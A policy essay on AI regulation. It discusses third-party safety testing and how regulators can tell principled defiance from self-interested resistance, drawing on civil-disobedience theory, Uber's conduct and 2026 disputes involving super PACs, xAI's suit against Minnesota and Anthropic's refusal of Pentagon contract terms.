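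Government testers do not need a company's goodwill, but the federal testing that OpenAI proposed would rely on methods that do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed measures for loss of control or for AI systems that improve themselves, and no system for certifying assessors. Under OpenAI's plan, a federal agency would develop the tests later with the companies it will test. The agency needs the companies' knowledge, but they would be helping to design their own tests. A company can pass an official test without obeying the rule behind it, as Volkswagen did, so government testers should vary their tests and keep some of them secret.

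Few people have the expertise for any of this work. Among those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A law that suddenly required every developer to hire an independent assessor could therefore produce long queues or superficial checks. When California still planned to require audits, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in an analysis that the 2030 start date would give the new auditing industry time to grow.

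A drafter could begin with the frontier companies and give assessors a legal right to enter company premises, see the test records and publish what they find, with redactions only for stated reasons. The law should also set a minimum list of tests, so a company cannot reduce its legal risk by promising almost nothing. A company that promised more than the minimum and fell short of its promise could be allowed to correct the lapse and explain it publicly before facing a fine. That would make it safer for companies to put their more ambitious safety policies back into legally enforceable documents.

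## Telling principled defiance from self-interested resistance

When developers resist a rule already in force, the regulator has to judge why. A developer who breaks the rule on principle may have found a real fault in it, and punishing her could win her admirers. A company that resists to save money needs a stronger reason to comply. Many developers will have both motives, and nobody can observe either directly.

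Most of the research relevant to this judgement is about protesters, criminal suspects, taxpayers and a taxi company. The AI cases show how firms behave but reveal little about what individual developers think.

### What makes lawbreaking look principled

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of civil disobedience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* summarises. On this account, a person breaks a law openly, without violence and out of sincere conviction, because she wants to change a law or policy. She also accepts the legal penalty, to show that she respects the rule of law. These conditions give onlookers reason to believe her, because someone who only wanted the benefit of breaking the law would normally hide it and try to avoid the penalty.

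A programmer who posts a banned model under her own name has acted openly, and if she stays to face prosecution, she has accepted the penalty. The condition of non-violence would be harder to meet. Rawls thought that acts likely to injure people were incompatible with civil disobedience, and a model that helps strangers build a weapon could injure many more people than a sit-in.

Critics have relaxed most of these conditions. Some point out that advance warning, which Rawls expected, lets the authorities prevent the protest. Others accept secrecy if the person takes responsibility later, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about American surveillance. The philosopher Robin Celikates observes that people often break the law for their own benefit, for example to stop a new highway through their neighbourhood. Candice Delmas adds that oppressed groups have a lot to gain from their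 own protests. A regulator therefore cannot dismiss a developer's objection as insincere just because the developer would profit if it succeeded.

Civil disobedience is also meant to send a message. The encyclopedia contrasts it with animal rescue, whose main purpose is to help the animals. A programmer who publishes a banned model so people can use it is closer to the rescuer. If she only wanted to make a point, she could publish the least dangerous model the ban covers.

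Other programmers may not care about these distinctions. Designers of printable guns attracted followers while using pseudonyms, and no study has measured which of Rawls's conditions affect programmers' opinion of a lawbreaker.

### How punishment and attitudes affect resistance

In *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993), the American criminologist Lawrence Sherman proposed that the same punishment can reduce offending, increase it or make no difference. He called the increase "defiance", even when offenders kept their later offences secret. He expected defiance when offenders think the punishment unfair, have weak ties to the authority or community behind it, feel condemned as people, and refuse to feel ashamed.

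His evidence included experiments in which American police randomly decided whether to arrest domestic violence suspects. In several cities, arrest reduced later violence among suspects with jobs but increased it among the unemployed, who may have had weaker ties to the community. If developers react similarly, a hobbyist whom a regulator publicly calls reckless is more likely to offend again than a company that needs customers and government contracts. A penalty notice that criticises a missing test, not the developer's character, would at least give the hobbyist less reason to feel condemned.

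Valerie Braithwaite, an Australian psychologist, studied the attitudes people take towards an authority, which she called motivational postures. The table applies her five postures to AI developers. Its examples and responses are inferences because her main evidence came from surveys of Australian taxpayers.

| Posture | Attitude to the regulator | Possible example in AI | Response to try first |
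|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Believes in the rule's purpose | Reports a dangerous result before the deadline | Thank the developer and use the report |
| Capitulation | Accepts the regulator's authority and goes along | Files what the form requires | Keep the form clear |
| Resistance | Thinks the regulator is unfair or hostile | Complains publicly about inspectors | Hear the complaint and answer it |
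| Disengagement | Does not care what the regulator wants | Never replies to letters | Use a gatekeeper, such as a cloud company |
| Game-playing | Treats the law as something to bend to its own purposes | Designs a model around a definition | Close the gap in the rule |

In *Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (2009), Braithwaite distinguishes people who resist from those who disengage or play games. People who resist dislike how an authority uses its power, so fairer treatment may win them over. The others doubt that it should have power over them at all, and courtesy alone is unlikely to change that. These postures can also differ within one company, where engineers may be committed to testing while lawyers look for a way around the duty to test.

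### Whether a company can be a civil disobedient

The people who run a company can act on conscience and risk its money for a cause, even though the company itself has no conscience, cannot go to prison, and has shareholders who bear the cost of any fine. The best reason to doubt a company's claim to civil disobedience is that it can treat a fine as a business expense. A protester who accepts a penalty shows that she takes the law seriously, but a company that has budgeted for the fine may only have judged that breaking the law was worth the money.

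American corporate law gives directors no general right to break the law for a good cause. Courts treat deliberate lawbreaking as a breach of directors' duties, even when it is profitable. In *Corporate Disobedience* (2019), the legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman accepts that such conduct raises serious moral concerns but argues that it has also contributed to innovation and legal change.

An earlier article by Pollman and Jordan Barry, *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. It uses the ride-hailing company Uber as a leading example. Such a company starts operating where the law is unclear or unfavourable, grows until banning it would be unpopular, and then asks its customers to lobby for it.

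In 2010 officials ordered Uber, then called UberCab, to stop operating in San Francisco without a taxi licence. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. When New York's mayor proposed limiting the number of cars in 2015, Uber changed its app to show customers the long waits it predicted under the limit and invited them to complain. The city shelved the plan but adopted a limit three years later. Uber also paid drivers' fines in several cities.

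Uber's conduct was partly open, but in 2017 *The New York Times* revealed that the company had also used software called Greyball to identify officials trying to catch its drivers. The app showed those officials cars that did not exist. This evasion weakens any claim that Uber was appealing to the public's sense of justice.

Many of the taxi rules protected existing taxi owners from competition, and passengers benefited when Uber ignored them, whatever its motives. A regulator should therefore judge a company's objection separately from the company's motives for making it. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because cities could write rules for Uber after it had started operating, but regulators cannot recall a dangerous open-weight model after its release.

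### Spending against state AI laws

Two networks of political groups spent heavily in the 2026 US elections to influence AI policy. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave the network $1 million, and that the company gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not use the money for elections.

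The networks' biggest contest was a June congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters rejected Bores's position. Bores thought the spending had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

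In November, Leading the Future lost its most expensive competitive race, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that most of the AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

This spending is lawful opposition, but Leading the Future was less open about one part of it. It sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges broke federal disclosure rules. People who want to persuade the public of a principle usually have little reason to obscure their spending, though political groups often do so for tactical reasons.

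The donors may sincerely believe that fifty different state laws would harm AI development, but they would also profit from weaker regulation. A regulator could learn more about their motives by asking which national duties they would accept. A donor who supports a strict national rule objects to having different laws in each state, while one who opposes every version probably objects to regulation itself. Public First's backers have interests too, since strict rules may burden their rivals more than themselves. Campaign donations reflect the views of a few rich people and companies, and engineers at the same companies may disagree.

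### xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota

Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violated free speech. Two days later, the company asked for an emergency order to block the law. The judge refused because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed. On 4 September he also refused a longer-lasting injunction, and xAI appealed the same day.

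Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge's view that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the US Justice Department supports xAI.

xAI's delay in filing suggests that it did not regard the law as an emergency, but it is weak evidence of whether the law is sound. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticised the late filing but still found real problems with the law, which in its view reached beyond the apps it was meant to target. Minnesota could test the company's objection by proposing a narrower ban. If breadth is the real problem, xAI should object much less to that version.

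The lawsuit also shows why a company in the United States seldom needs to break a law to challenge it. xAI sued before the ban took effect, whereas protesters have often had to break a law before they could test it in court. A developer who publishes a banned model and then argues about the law should have to explain why she could not have sued first.

Opposition to a rule can also continue after the rule is repealed. Colorado had already repealed its law against discrimination by AI systems when Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the law was still at the centre of a federal campaign against state rules. Softening a rule may satisfy the developers who have to obey it but not politicians who use it as a symbol.

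### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree.

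Amodei refused on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He argued that AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the transition.

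Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said publicly it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions. Officials also feared that Anthropic might disable its software during an operation. As evidence, they said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei's statement says that the company never objected to particular operations.

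In March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The company says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It sued, and the courts have split:

- On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, as Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reports.
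- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and not because of its views on AI safety.
- On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought that the court would probably agree.

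The Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic refused the contract term publicly, gave moral reasons, and risked a heavy loss. But this was not civil disobedience, because refusing a contract term breaks no law. The company's motive may not have been purely moral either, since a reputation for safety can attract staff and customers. Still, because Anthropic risked so much, simple profit-seeking is a less likely explanation for its refusal than for a company's fight against a costly rule.

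The two appeals court opinions differ on how much honesty matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. A regulator can draw on both opinions by basing the finding of a violation on conduct and considering openness when setting the penalty.

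In this dispute the government wanted fewer restrictions and the developer wanted more, so a regulator who only counted refusals would mistake the developer's refusal for resistance to safety. The same mistake could happen under a presidential memo in June that required suppliers to get approval before disabling or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. If a developer found a dangerous flaw and could not get approval in time, fixing it anyway would defy the memo in the interest of safety.

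Anthropic's refusal drew praise but did not become an industry norm. Common Dreams quoted a progressive commentator who thought Amodei deserved credit, but it also noted that xAI had already signed an agreement with the Pentagon and that Google was close to one.

### Two general views of resistance

Some critics think that warnings about backlash mainly serve to weaken oversight. A company has a reason to predict backlash whether or not it expects any, because it loses nothing by doing so and may get a weaker rule. If the regulator does weaken the rule, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. A lobbyist could even cite reactance experiments on students to argue against an independent audit.

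Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety tools both to avoid existing laws and to steer future ones towards voluntary standards. One of their examples is Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, in which he wrote that the young science of AI evaluation was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They also cite Casper and colleagues, who compare demands for more evidence before regulating AI to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics.

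Yew and Judge do not claim that the tools are useless or that the companies are always insincere. An argument that helps a company can still be true, such as the argument that evaluators lack agreed tests for some dangers.

Others think many technology rules deserve resistance because they come too early. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technologies repeatedly provoke wonder, then fear, then bad laws. Legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and agencies struggle to update rules that no longer fit. He cites a Mississippi law requiring social media companies to check users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state. Dickinson would rely mostly on general laws, such as those against fraud and negligence, which already apply to new technologies.

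Both views predict that large companies will influence the rules, so industry support for a rule is no better proof that the rule is good than industry opposition. They differ mainly over how much harm waiting would do. General laws work best when a court can identify who caused a harm and make them pay. Such laws offer little protection against an engineered pandemic, because no company could compensate the victims. Dickinson's argument is more persuasive against rules with fixed technical details, such as a compute threshold that legislators rarely update.

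A regulator can ask anyone who calls a rule premature what evidence would show that it was time for the rule. A sincere critic should be able to name some. If a company names such evidence but raises a new objection once it appears, its original objection was probably never about timing.

### What to measure

No single sign can show whether a developer's defiance is principled or self-interested, so a regulator should look for several that support the same conclusion. No study has tested the signs in this table on AI developers.

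| Sign | Suggests principled objection | Suggests self-interest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff surveys | Engineers object even where their employer would gain from the rule | Only executives and investors object | Staff may own shares or share the company's culture |
| Timing of filings | The company objects early and consistently | Objections appear just before a deadline or a launch | Small developers may lack lawyers |
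| Quality of filings | The company explains the fault and proposes a workable alternative | Vague claims of harm that change once answered | Rich companies can buy well-written filings |
| Moves abroad | The company gives up sales to avoid conduct it thinks wrong | It moves the regulated work but keeps selling to the same customers | Cheaper electricity or staff may explain the move |
| Praise from peers | Competitors and people with nothing to gain praise the refusal | Praise comes mostly from investors and trade groups | A few loud people can look like a consensus |

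To detect a change in norms, the regulator needs to survey developers before and after the rule takes effect. Suppose 20 out of 100 developers say beforehand that they would admire someone who openly refused to comply, and 30 out of 100 say so a year later. With samples this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the 10-point rise could be due to chance. With 400 developers in each survey, the margin falls to about 6 points, and the same rise would be good evidence of a change. Surveying developers in a place without the rule would help show whether the rule caused the change.

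If people who used to hide that they break the rule start to publish under their own names, they probably expect less disapproval than before. If people who broke it openly begin to hide, they may expect more disapproval, or may only fear a larger penalty. A survey can help tell these two explanations apart.

### When to revise a rule and when to hold firm

The regulator should first ask whether an objection is correct, whoever makes it. It has good reason to revise a rule if developers who obey it report the same fault as those who refuse, if compliance is technically impossible, or if the required test fails to detect the danger. It should keep the rule if the only objection is the cost of compliance, or if the developer also rejects a narrower rule that would fix the reported fault. It should be most reluctant to relax a rule where a mistake could cause irreversible harm.

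Growing admiration for people who break a rule is a reason to investigate the rule, but does not by itself justify repealing it. If developers admire a colleague for refusing to fill in a pointless form, the regulator can drop the form with little harm. But if the colleague published a model that could help people make biological weapons, the regulator needs to keep the restriction and publish better evidence of the danger.

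Companies can also learn from a revision that breaking a rule is the quickest way to change it. To avoid this, the regulator can accept objections from everyone on the same terms, give reasons for each change, and apply changes only to future conduct. Developers who broke the old rule would still be penalized, but those who did so openly, harmed nobody and stayed to explain themselves could be penalized less severely than those who hid what they had done.
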